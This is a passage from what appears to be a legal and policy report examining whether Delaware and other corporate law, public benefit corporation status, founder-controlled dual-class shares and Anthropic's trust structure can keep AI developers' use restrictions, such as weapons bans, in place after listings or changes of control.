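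Known misuse of an AI model could lead to liability of this kind, but a breach of the use policy alone would not. If safety staff repeatedly told the board that an image model was producing child sexual abuse material and that the company was breaking the law by continuing to supply the model, directors who knowingly did nothing would risk liability. If the staff instead reported that customers were running lawful political campaigns in breach of the policy, the directors could ignore the report or change the policy. The oversight duty therefore does least to protect restrictions on lawful, profitable uses, which are the restrictions most at risk under a new owner.

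Executives can face similar claims, because a 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that officers owe oversight duties comparable to those of directors. This matters for a developer because executives usually see reports of misuse before the board does.

### Suing a controlling shareholder after 2025

A founder with most of the votes can decide whether a restriction stays. The business judgment rule normally protects that decision if the founder gains nothing from it that other shareholders do not. But suppose the founder also owns a military robotics company, and the developer drops its weapons ban to license its model cheaply to that company. The founder is then on both sides of the deal, and Delaware courts traditionally made a controller in that position prove that both the price and the process were fair.

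In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21, which made deals with controlling shareholders harder to challenge. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) traces the law partly to concern over *Match Group*, a decision that had extended fairness review of controllers' transactions. After *Match*, a controller who wanted the protection of the business judgment rule needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. Under the amended law, either approval is enough for most deals, although a controller who buys out the public shareholders still needs both. The law also presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock-exchange rules.

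The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the plaintiff had challenged the energy company Clearway's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. Clearway's lawyers argued that the law does not abolish claims for breach of duty but "prescribes the framework for adjudicating them," Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State's Business Law* (2026) reported. In practice the framework can end a case, because a qualifying approval protects directors and controllers from both damages and court orders affecting the deal (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026).

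A defective approval gives no such protection. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to apply the new protections at an early stage of *Dodiya v. Franklin*. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* quotes the court as citing a "striking breakdown in corporate governance." Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes allegations that a conflicted insider leaked confidential information to the buyer. The company had also told shareholders that its chief executive was walled off from the sale, but he allegedly kept receiving confidential papers.

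Courts can still find that a special committee served the founders. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a share restructuring meant to preserve the founders' voting control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*, shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee acted to appease the founders. In November, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported that Cloudflare had received permission to seek immediate review.

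Delaware legislators changed the state's corporate law partly because they feared losing companies to other states. Tesla and SpaceX both moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf, and Tesla set its minimum at 3 percent. At a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $30 billion of shares, so in effect only the largest institutions could challenge a controller's decision. Nevada generally holds directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law, and expressly lets them consider employees, customers and the community. A Nevada board could therefore more easily defend keeping a costly restriction, but shareholders would have even less chance of reversing a decision to drop one.

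### A refused contract, from demand to judgment

Suppose an AI developer is an ordinary Delaware corporation, listed on a stock exchange, with $10 billion in annual revenue and nine directors. The board turns down a defence contract worth $500 million a year, or 5 percent of revenue, because the customer wants to use the model in ways the developer forbids. A shareholder thinks the directors put their own politics ahead of the company's interests.

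A shareholder would probably begin by asking for internal records. Simeone's case suggests that disagreement with the decision, or a fall in the share price, would not entitle her to them. Even with better evidence, she might get little, because Senate Bill 21 generally limits shareholders to formal records such as minutes and board papers. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds the Validity of Senate Bill 21* (2026) presents this limit as a check on vexatious demands. The judgment against Simeone came almost a year after his first demand.

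Next she would have to show that she may sue. The lost revenue harmed the company, so the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to bring it. If she asks the board to sue and it refuses, the business judgment rule protects the refusal too. She can skip the request only by showing that at least half the directors, here five of the nine, could not consider it impartially. A director might be unable to do so because they received a personal benefit, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone in either position.

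She must support this with specific facts before she can obtain evidence from the company through the court. In June 2026, Will also applied Senate Bill 21's stronger presumption of independence at this stage, according to A&O Shearman. If seven of the nine directors qualified as independent under exchange rules, she would have to overcome that presumption for at least three of them.

The company would then ask the court to dismiss the case. The result would depend mainly on why the directors refused the contract and what they stood to gain.

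| What the shareholder can show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The board discussed the contract and cited staff departures and legal liability | Dismissal |
| The board gave the contract little thought, but had no conflict and did not act in bad faith | Probably dismissal, if the charter waives damages for carelessness |
| The chief executive secretly owned part of the rival that won the contract, and five directors depended on him | The case probably proceeds, and the defendants may have to prove fairness |
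| Minutes show that five directors expected the refusal to harm the company permanently and approved it solely for personal moral reasons | A claim of bad faith could reach trial |

The shareholder could not easily argue that the refusal was waste, because the company gave no asset away. If she won at trial, any damages would go to the company, and the court would have to estimate the company's lost profit, which would be less than the $500 million in revenue.

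A shareholder who loses a suit over a use restriction can still campaign to replace the directors at annual meetings. If a new board accepted a contract that the restriction had ruled out, the business judgment rule would protect it from shareholders who wanted the restriction kept.

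## Public benefit corporations and how firmly they hold a purpose

Directors of an ordinary company must be able to connect a refused contract to the company's value, while directors of a public benefit corporation may also defend the refusal because it benefits other people. Maryland passed the first law creating such companies in 2010 and Delaware followed in 2013, according to Dammann's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024). Delaware's law makes it legally safer for a board to keep a costly use restriction, but does little to stop a board from dropping one. Since 2020, the board has also been able to end the company's public benefit status with the approval of holders of a simple majority of the shares.

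### What directors must balance

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's corporation law govern public benefit corporations. Ordinary company law applies except where these sections differ, so a public benefit corporation still seeks profit and its shareholders still elect the board. Its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its share certificates and meeting notices must disclose its status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The effect can be of almost any kind, including artistic, medical, religious or scientific.

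Section 365 requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter, but it does not rank them. A board considering a contract for autonomous weapons would have to weigh the revenue, the soldiers and civilians whom the weapons might protect or kill, and the stated benefit, and could reasonably accept or refuse the contract.

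Critics of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation objected to this lack of ranking. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, argued that the new company's directors would have no duty to put OpenAI's charitable mission first.

The law also gives directors broad protection. Directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest satisfy their duties unless they strike a balance that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, compares this to the business judgment rule, with a loose test of reasonableness in place of good faith. Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest, which matters at a developer whose founders sit on the board.

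Even directors who fail this test will rarely pay damages. The usual charter waiver does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, however, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance is not treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter provides otherwise. Founders who want future directors to be exposed to damages for ignoring the public benefit would therefore have to write that into the charter.

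### The report to shareholders

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success.

The board chooses both the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. A developer could measure its contribution to humanity by the number of scientists using its models and leave out its military customers. The law does not require the company to publish its statement or have it audited by an outside party, though the charter or bylaws can require either. A shareholder might not learn from even a complete and accurate statement whether the company still enforces its weapons clause.

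### Who can sue, and how many shares they need

The people who are supposed to benefit cannot enforce the duty. Under Section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the stated benefit. Dammann gives the example of a company whose charter commits it to supporting a particular city's economy. The city could not sue if the company ignored that commitment. Civilians likewise could not sue under this law if an AI developer founded to benefit humanity sold its models for weapons that harmed them.

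Shareholders can sue if they own, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the company's outstanding shares. When the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2 percent. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, so at that price a plaintiff would need 24,097 shares to reach $2 million. A group of 241 people with 100 shares each would qualify.

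The $2 million alternative matters a great deal at a company of Anthropic's size. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Two percent of that is $30 billion, a stake very few investors could assemble. Before the listing, shareholders needed 2 percent to sue over Anthropic's purpose. Going public therefore made such suits much easier to bring, although it also brought in investors who may care less about that purpose.

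The number of shares needed depends on the market price on the day the suit begins. At $100 a share, 20,000 would be enough. Plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf. One of these, section 327, requires them to have owned shares when the board made the decision they are challenging. A campaign group that bought its shares after Anthropic dropped a restriction would normally be too late.

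A successful suit might not achieve much. Dammann points out that neglecting a public benefit often costs shareholders nothing, so they may have no financial loss to recover. A court could perhaps order the directors to reconsider, but they could then reach the same decision and document it more carefully. It is also uncertain how strictly judges would apply the balancing test. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, counted the lack of court decisions on directors' duties among the main obstacles to wider use of the form.

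### Why a broad purpose does not protect a particular restriction

Suppose Anthropic's board decides in 2027 to permit fully autonomous weapons. The directors hear from engineers who now think the models are reliable enough, from military officials who expect fewer civilian deaths, and from staff who object. They then record their view that helping democracies defend themselves serves humanity in the long term.

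A shareholder challenging that decision would have to show that no person of sound judgment could approve it. She would almost certainly fail, because the Department of War has demanded that permission and Amodei has not ruled such weapons out for good. The same board could have kept the ban by recording that the models were still unreliable and that the risk to civilians outweighed the revenue. Anthropic's stated purpose, humanity's long-term benefit, is compatible with both decisions.

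A more specific purpose would help somewhat. Because the legal definition includes reducing negative effects, a charter could name "preventing the use of AI in fully autonomous weapons" as the company's public benefit. Directors who approved such a use would find the decision much harder to defend. But they would still only have to balance that benefit against the other interests, and a large contract or a serious threat to the country might justify an exception. A founder who wants an absolute ban would do better to put it in a separate charter clause limiting the company's business, the kind of limit Laster described in the Meta case.

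The balancing duty might matter more when the company is for sale. An ordinary board selling for cash must take the best price, even if a lower bidder promises to keep a weapons ban. Section 365 makes no exception for sales, so a public benefit corporation's board could argue that it may consider the promise. Shareholders could answer that the duty to get the best price comes from court decisions that the section does not mention. The board's argument seems stronger on the wording, but without a precedent, relying on it to turn down billions of dollars would be risky.

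### How a company adopts the status and gives it up

A company can be founded as a public benefit corporation or become one later by amending its charter. Delaware's 2013 law required approval from 90 percent of the outstanding shares for a conversion, and legislators lowered this to two thirds in 2015. Justia's *2019 Delaware Code* (2019) contains the two-thirds rule, which also covered mergers that would turn shareholders' stock into shares of a public benefit corporation.

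In July 2020 Delaware reduced the shareholder vote required for a conversion to a majority of the outstanding shares. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) explained that the change applied both to becoming a public benefit corporation and to ceasing to be one, whether by charter amendment or by merger. Delaware also abolished the special appraisal rights that came with a conversion, according to Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). Appraisal lets shareholders who oppose a transaction have a court value their shares and the company pay them that value in cash, so a conversion that many shareholders opposed could have been expensive.

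The 2020 amendments made it easier for companies to give up public benefit status as well as adopt it, though Potter Anderson presented them as help for companies that wanted to adopt it. Before the amendments, a founder with 34 percent of the votes could stop a company from giving up the status, but now the founder needs half unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

The board must also approve the amendment, but Dammann doubts this is much of an obstacle, because shareholders can elect new directors and, under the default rules, remove the old ones at any time. He also warns that a public benefit corporation that gives up a lot of profit becomes a takeover target. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $80 because of its weapons ban and would be worth $100 without it. An investor could buy 51 percent at $90, install new directors, convert the company into an ordinary corporation, lift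 the ban and sell at a profit.

An investor who took control of a public benefit corporation could lift a ban in its use policy without converting it to an ordinary corporation. New directors could remove the ban under the existing charter and defend the decision as a different balance of the same interests. Founders can require a two-thirds vote to end the company's benefit-corporation status, but that protects the charter's wording and does not make a restriction found only in the use policy any harder to change. Anthropic has a further safeguard against such a takeover because a trust elects most of its directors, an arrangement that benefit-corporation law does not require.

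### How xAI dropped its status

Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit status without a public announcement. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), an extract from the state's business register, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company's stated purpose was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment", and Nevada law required an outsider to assess its performance every year and a report to be published.

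Nevada's records show that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024, according to TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI secretly changed its public benefit corporation status*. Earlier that year, Musk had sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. xAI later merged with the social network X, and the combined company did not restore the status. In May 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in the OpenAI litigation.

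The public learned from CNBC that xAI had given up its public benefit corporation status more than a year earlier. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relayed CNBC's finding that xAI had not produced the expected reports on its social and environmental impact. A video summary on Dailymotion credits Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, with finding the filings. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it.

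The filing was a public record throughout, but xAI was a private company with no stock-market investors to notify. If its own lawyer did not know about the change, customers could hardly be expected to know. The missing reports also suggest that xAI's public benefit status did little to constrain the company before the change.

It is harder to say how the change affected xAI's conduct. CNBC noted that a month later the company began running dozens of gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, and that promised pollution controls had not appeared. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI, alleging that it had violated the Clean Air Act. But that law applies to companies of every legal form, and xAI had probably planned its power supply before May 2024. There is also no evidence that xAI loosened a use restriction because it had lost its public benefit status, and its stated purpose had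 not mentioned use restrictions. xAI had already given up its formal commitment to the public when SpaceX bought it.

### Listed companies that kept, adopted or abandoned the form

A listed company has to ask its shareholders before making this change, so it cannot do it as quietly. The first listed public benefit corporation, the university operator Laureate Education, sold shares to the public in February 2017. At least nine more followed in 2020 and 2021, according to Pomerantz's *Shareholder Interests Appear to Remain Front and Center in Public Benefit Corporations*.

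Vital Farms, an egg producer, became a public benefit corporation in 2017 and remained one when it went public in 2020, raising $204 million. The law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that Vital Farms and two other early examples had presented their missions to investors as a central reason to buy the shares. This approach works best when customers will pay more because of the mission, as they do for eggs from pasture-raised hens. An AI developer that bans military customers could also attract some buyers, but it would give up the military's very large business.

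Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became a public benefit corporation in 2021, when it was already listed. ImpactAlpha reported that the conversion had 99 percent shareholder support. Veeva's general counsel, Josh Faddis, said the company did not see it as a trade-off with financial performance and thought it would make Veeva more durable. Its executives also expected customers to trust it more with their data. The vote is good evidence that investors will accept the form when they don't expect it to reduce their returns, but it provides little evidence of how they would vote if the purpose required giving up a large contract.

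On 3 June 2026, shareholders of Allbirds, a shoe company, voted to remove its public benefit status by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to its *Form 8-K* (2026). After sustained losses, the company had agreed to sell its footwear business and brand, and planned to use up to $50 million from convertible notes to enter electronics infrastructure. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that the company proposed the change in status because of the asset sale. The company is now called Smartbird, and its *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) describes it simply as "a Delaware corporation".

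Allbirds was failing, and its shareholders were choosing a new business for which the old purpose no longer made sense. They were not giving up the purpose to increase profits at a healthy company. Even so, only about one vote in a thousand opposed the change. An AI developer that sold its models in a crisis and kept only its data centres could probably drop its purpose just as easily.

### What studies of these companies found

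Dorff and colleagues examined all 295 Delaware public benefit corporations that received early-stage investment between 2013 and 2019. These companies raised more than $2.5 billion, much of it from conventional venture capital funds. Their funding rounds were slightly smaller than those of ordinary start-ups, and companies selling to consumers raised more on average than the others. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies adopt the status for marketing, or "purpose washing", though the researchers also considered other explanations. They concluded that investors tolerated the status but rarely invested because of it.

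The study covers who invested, not whether the companies kept their promises. Dammann came closer to that question by reading the charters of all 19 public benefit corporations that had been listed by the end of 2023, leaving out one shell company that had not yet acquired a business. He matched 17 of them with 20 ordinary Delaware companies each (340 in total) that were similar in size and had been on the stock market for the same number of years.

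Only four of the 19 charters required more than a simple majority to remove the benefit status or change the stated purpose. Thirteen of the other 15 had such requirements for different provisions, so the founders rarely objected to them in general. Nine companies had shares with unequal votes, which can preserve a purpose for as long as the founders believe in it. Eleven had at least one of these two protections.

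Dammann found no charter that made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. All 17 public benefit corporations and the ordinary companies matched with them waived damages against directors as far as the law allowed. He also scored each charter from zero to six for provisions that shield directors from shareholder pressure, such as staggered elections. Public benefit corporations averaged 5.06 and ordinary companies 5.00, a negligible difference.

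He found certification more encouraging. B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental performance, had certified 12 of the 19 companies or their subsidiaries. Sixteen had at least one sign of commitment, whether certification, unequal voting or higher voting thresholds, and Dammann thought this eased the fear that companies adopt the form only for show. That conclusion is generous, because certification covers past conduct, as he acknowledges, and founders of ordinary companies also use extra votes to keep control for reasons unrelated to any public purpose.

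These companies were also much smaller than Anthropic. The matched group had an average market value of about $4.3 billion, and Anthropic listed at roughly 350 times that. *Securities Fraud in Public Benefit Companies?* (2025), a review of a book by Dorff, argued that the form would matter little unless some of its users succeeded as public companies. Anthropic's listing is a much larger test of the form, but one company's experience is not enough to establish how most boards behave.

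### Willing and unwilling directors

Supporters of the public benefit corporation value it because its directors, unlike those of craigslist, can say openly that they accepted lower profits for the sake of other people. They do not have to present a moral decision as a way to retain engineers or protect the brand.

Dorff and colleagues cite Joan Heminway and Peter Molk, who argue that this freedom adds little because ordinary company law already gives boards enough room to pursue social goals. This is true of most decisions, because the business judgment rule requires only a rational link to the company's value. The public benefit form matters when that link is missing and directors refuse a contract solely for moral reasons. A public benefit corporation's directors could answer a claim of bad faith by showing that they had weighed the loss against the benefit to others, as the law requires.

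Critics of the public benefit corporation worry about directors who do not share its purpose. Dammann quotes Dorff's 2017 judgment that the laws' mechanisms for holding companies to their stated benefits "are, for the most part, toothless". Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon stress that shareholders keep control and can vote to give up the status. Both criticisms apply to AI developers. If a board wants to sell to the military, the beneficiaries of the company's purpose cannot sue, and shareholders of a listed developer can sue but must meet a nearly impossible standard.

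Scholars have proposed compulsory certification, independent social audits and stricter reporting, but Dammann thinks it is too early for new legal requirements. Most law firms that took a public benefit corporation to the stock market had done so only once, and companies with more experienced advisers were more likely to protect their purpose in the charter. Better drafting could make public benefit status harder to remove. But an auditor checking whether a developer benefits humanity could approve its work before and after it dropped a weapons ban, unless the charter or the audit standard named that ban.

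## Founder control through shares with extra votes

Founders who keep most of a company's votes can protect a use restriction without relying on benefit-corporation law. They can elect directors who support it and vote down a merger or charter amendment that threatens it. Dual-class shares let them keep that power after selling most of the company. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have such shares, so their founders could keep or drop a costly restriction against the wishes of every other shareholder.

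### How a minority owner keeps a majority of the votes

Suppose a developer's founders hold 100 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 400 million shares with one vote each. The founders own 20 percent of the shares but cast 1 billion of the 1.4 billion votes, or 71.4 percent. An investor who bought every public share would own 80 percent of the company but have only 28.6 percent of the votes. A hostile buyer therefore could not take over the company to lift its weapons ban.

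The founders lose their majority when their ownership falls to about 9.1 percent. If they own a fraction *f* of all the shares, they have 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* held by the public, and the two sides are equal when 10*f* = 1 − *f*, or *f* = 1/11. In this example, the founders could sell about 54 million of their 100 million shares and still outvote everyone else, assuming the shares they sold dropped to one vote each.

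Founders' shares usually carry ten votes for each vote on an ordinary share, according to Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings, though some companies use a ratio of 20 to one. At 20 to one, founders need only 4.8 percent of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. A company can lower that threshold further by issuing shares with no votes.

### Sale, departure and death

Shares with extra votes usually convert into ordinary shares when the holder sells them. If the founders in the example sold their whole stake to one buyer, that buyer would get 100 million votes out of 500 million, or 20 percent. The founders therefore cannot transfer their 71.4 percent of the votes by selling their shares, but they can use those votes to approve a merger that gives the buyer the entire company.

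Transfers to family trusts and partnerships are a common exception, and SpaceX allows them for Elon Musk's shares. Founders can also keep their votes after leaving a management job. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer run Alphabet but still control it.

Some companies set an end date, or sunset, for the extra votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, recommends phasing them out within seven years. A sunset can also depend on an event. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of its votes through a single share, which lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

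Without a sunset clause, a founder can keep control after losing the ability to exercise it. *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) describes how Sumner Redstone kept control of the media company Viacom at 93, while a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90 percent of the company's equity but had no say in the dispute. After Redstone's death, his controlling stake was to stay in a trust for decades, and most of the trustees had no proven experience of leading large listed companies. If an AI developer had the same arrangement, trustees unknown to its users could inherit the final decision on its weapons policy.

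### Why founders might hold out, and why they might not

At an ordinary listed company, shareholders who object to the company refusing a defence contract can elect new directors at the next annual meeting. They cannot do that if a founder has most of the votes. Page and Brin made a general argument for this kind of control when they listed Google in 2004, writing that its structure was "designed for stability over long time horizons". In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board still defends the extra votes, saying they insulate the company from short-term pressure and so help it take on large projects such as AI. The board does not mention protecting limits on how customers use that AI.

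A founder with a small stake also loses little when a restriction reduces profit. If a restriction costs the company $500 million in profit, a founder who owns 9.1 percent loses about $45 million and the other shareholders lose $455 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel treat this gap as a danger, because the founder can pursue personal aims largely at other people's expense. Someone who wants a developer to keep its weapons ban might welcome the gap, because it makes the ban less expensive for the founder to keep.

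Extra votes don't stop investors from selling their shares, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money or pay employees in stock. They also give a founder no power over a government that threatens to cancel contracts, as the Department of War did with Anthropic.

The main objection to founder control is that it protects a restriction only while the founder supports it. A founder who changes his mind, wants government business or comes under political pressure can drop the restriction without persuading any other shareholder.

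### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet has three classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, counts 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each, 836 million Class B shares with ten, and 5.46 billion Class C shares with none. The Class B shares make up 6.9 percent of the total but have 58.9 percent of the votes. They have a majority despite being below the 9.1 percent threshold because nearly half of Alphabet's shares have no vote. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, so issuing more of them dilutes the founders' ownership without weakening their control.

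Page has 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin 25.3 percent, so together they hold a majority, but neither does alone. If Brin sold all his Class B shares and they converted to Class A, Page's share of the votes would rise to only about 35 percent. They still had their joint majority when Google withdrew its weapons pledge.

Meta has a simpler structure, with one-vote Class A shares and ten-vote Class B shares. Based on the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B made up 13.5 percent of the shares and 60.9 percent of the votes in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to the shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He could sell roughly a third of his Class B shares before losing his voting majority. Outside shareholders could not have forced or blocked Meta's decision to open Llama to US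 defence agencies.

Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. According to investingLive (2026), the company's May 2026 filing showed that he held 12.3 percent of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6 percent of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1 percent of the votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, states that his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the board as long as he holds most of the votes in that class.

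This second right does not depend on the 9.1 percent threshold. If the other Class B holders kept their shares, Musk could sell about 93 percent of his own and still choose most of the directors on those terms. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), pension fund overseers complained that he could therefore be dismissed only if he voted against himself. Musk thus has the final say over Grok's use policy.

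Alphabet and Meta both loosened their limits on military work under founders whom investors could not remove. This supports the objection to founder control more than the argument for it, although outside investors might have demanded the same changes sooner if they had been in charge.

### What shareholders have asked Alphabet and Meta to do

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Proposals about how AI is used typically request a report, so even one that passes would not restrict any customer.

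In 2022, Alphabet shareholders asked the board to reassess its policies on supporting military and militarised policing agencies. According to The Jerusalem Post, the proposal focused on Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. The board argued that Google's existing processes and principles governed such work. PRI, a responsible-investment network, lists the proposal as receiving 9.22 percent of the vote in its database entry *Report on Policies Regarding Military and Militarized Policing Agencies*.

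In 2025, Alphabet shareholders voted on another proposal, for an independent report on how the company checks whether customers' use of its products and services for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms in conflict zones. The proposal received 4.50 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*. TechGraph put the votes in favour at 562 million. Excluding about 8.4 billion Class B votes, the number Alphabet had a year later, would raise support to roughly 14 percent.

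In the 2026 proposal, Zevin Asset Management and other investors asked Alphabet to report on how gaps in its controls could help governments use its services for surveillance, profiling and targeting. They argued that Google had accepted terms in the Nimbus contract that limited its ability to restrict the government's use of its cloud, in apparent conflict with its acceptable-use policy. If they are right, a contract overrode Google's public rules without any change in who controlled the company. Alphabet's reply described its privacy safeguards, audits and board oversight but did not address Nimbus.

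A coalition of investors managing $1.15 trillion also pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The day before the meeting, Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the fund had backed the campaign. The Zevin proposal still received only 6 percent of the vote.

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes voting results by share class. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates outside support by assuming every Class B share voted with the board and subtracting those votes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the totals needed for the same calculation, including the 342.3 million Class B shares present at the company's May meeting.

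| Proposal in 2026 | All votes | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alphabet: report on data privacy, including government surveillance and targeting | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Meta: report on human rights due diligence | 4.1% | 13.3% |
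| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.2% |
| Meta: end the dual-class structure | 26.4% | 84.9% |

These estimates are upper limits, because support among other shareholders was lower if some Class B holders voted for a proposal or did not vote. Outside shareholders would have rejected every AI proposal in the table on their own, so the founders' votes decided only the proposals on equal voting.

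Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 7.6 percent in 2026. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, thinks shareholders are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. A vote against requiring a report is weak evidence of an investor's views on weapons or surveillance. But these results give little reason to expect that, if all shares had equal votes, shareholders would restore restrictions that founders have dropped.

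### Returns and the effect of age

Dual-class listings have become much more common. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counted 15 dual-class companies among the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025. Across all industries, 37 of 90 newly listed companies were dual-class, or 41 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the whole period since 1980. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports a similar rise in its own data and finds that founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital account for much of the recent growth.

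Investors in dual-class technology companies have done well on average. Ritter calculated three-year returns from the first day's closing price for companies that listed between 1980 and 2024. The 309 dual-class technology companies returned 42.7 percent and beat companies of similar size and valuation by 18.6 percentage points. The 3,025 single-class technology companies returned 19.7 percent and trailed similar companies by 2.4 points. Outside technology, both types trailed similar companies, dual-class by 12.1 points and single-class by 13.8.

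These figures do not establish that extra votes improve performance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) suggests that founders get more control when capital is plentiful and they can bargain harder with investors. Founders of unusually promising companies may also have the bargaining power to get extra votes, and their companies might have done well under any structure. In a 2008 survey, Adams and Ferreira found the research on costs and benefits inconclusive.

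Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's main argument, which is about the long run. They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but that advantage is likely to shrink as markets change and the founder ages. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, gave lifetime control to two founders aged 26 and 28, who could remain in charge for 50 years. Founders also often sell shares to diversify their wealth, which leaves them with less to lose from a bad decision.

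Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 10 percent of a company, and giving up control would raise its value by $10 billion. The founder would gain $1 billion. If control is worth $2 billion to the founder in pay, influence and prestige, the founder will keep it, and the other shareholders will miss out on $9 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore propose ending the extra votes after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

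Critics answer that investors knew the terms when they bought the shares, and that founders might refuse to list without lasting control. A commentary on LexBlog objects to the assumption that a founder denied extra votes would list with equal ones, since the founder could instead keep the company private or sell it. Either choice could be worse for a use restriction than a dual-class listing, because a private developer discloses less and a buyer can write its own policy. Marc Moore proposed a different kind of sunset on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, based on the transfer of the founder's shares.

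Bebchuk and Kastiel judge these structures by their value to shareholders, so their remedy could remove a founder who was protecting the public at shareholders' expense. If a developer went public in 2026 with a ten-year sunset on its founder's extra votes, its outside shareholders would decide in 2036 whether to extend them. The votes on equal voting at Alphabet and Meta suggest they would refuse. To make a weapons ban last beyond that date, the founder would need to write it into the charter, with a high threshold for amendment, while still holding enough votes to do so.

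## Anthropic's trust and share classes after its 2026 listing

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, its seven co-founders controlled 50.1 percent of the company's general votes through a single share with no claim on profits. This majority does not depend on how many other shares they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, so the founders do not control the board. Ordinary investors cannot outvote either group, so the listing gave new shareholders little power over Anthropic's use restrictions. The restrictions now depend mainly on the founders, the trustees and, on some questions, the employees.

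### Five classes of share

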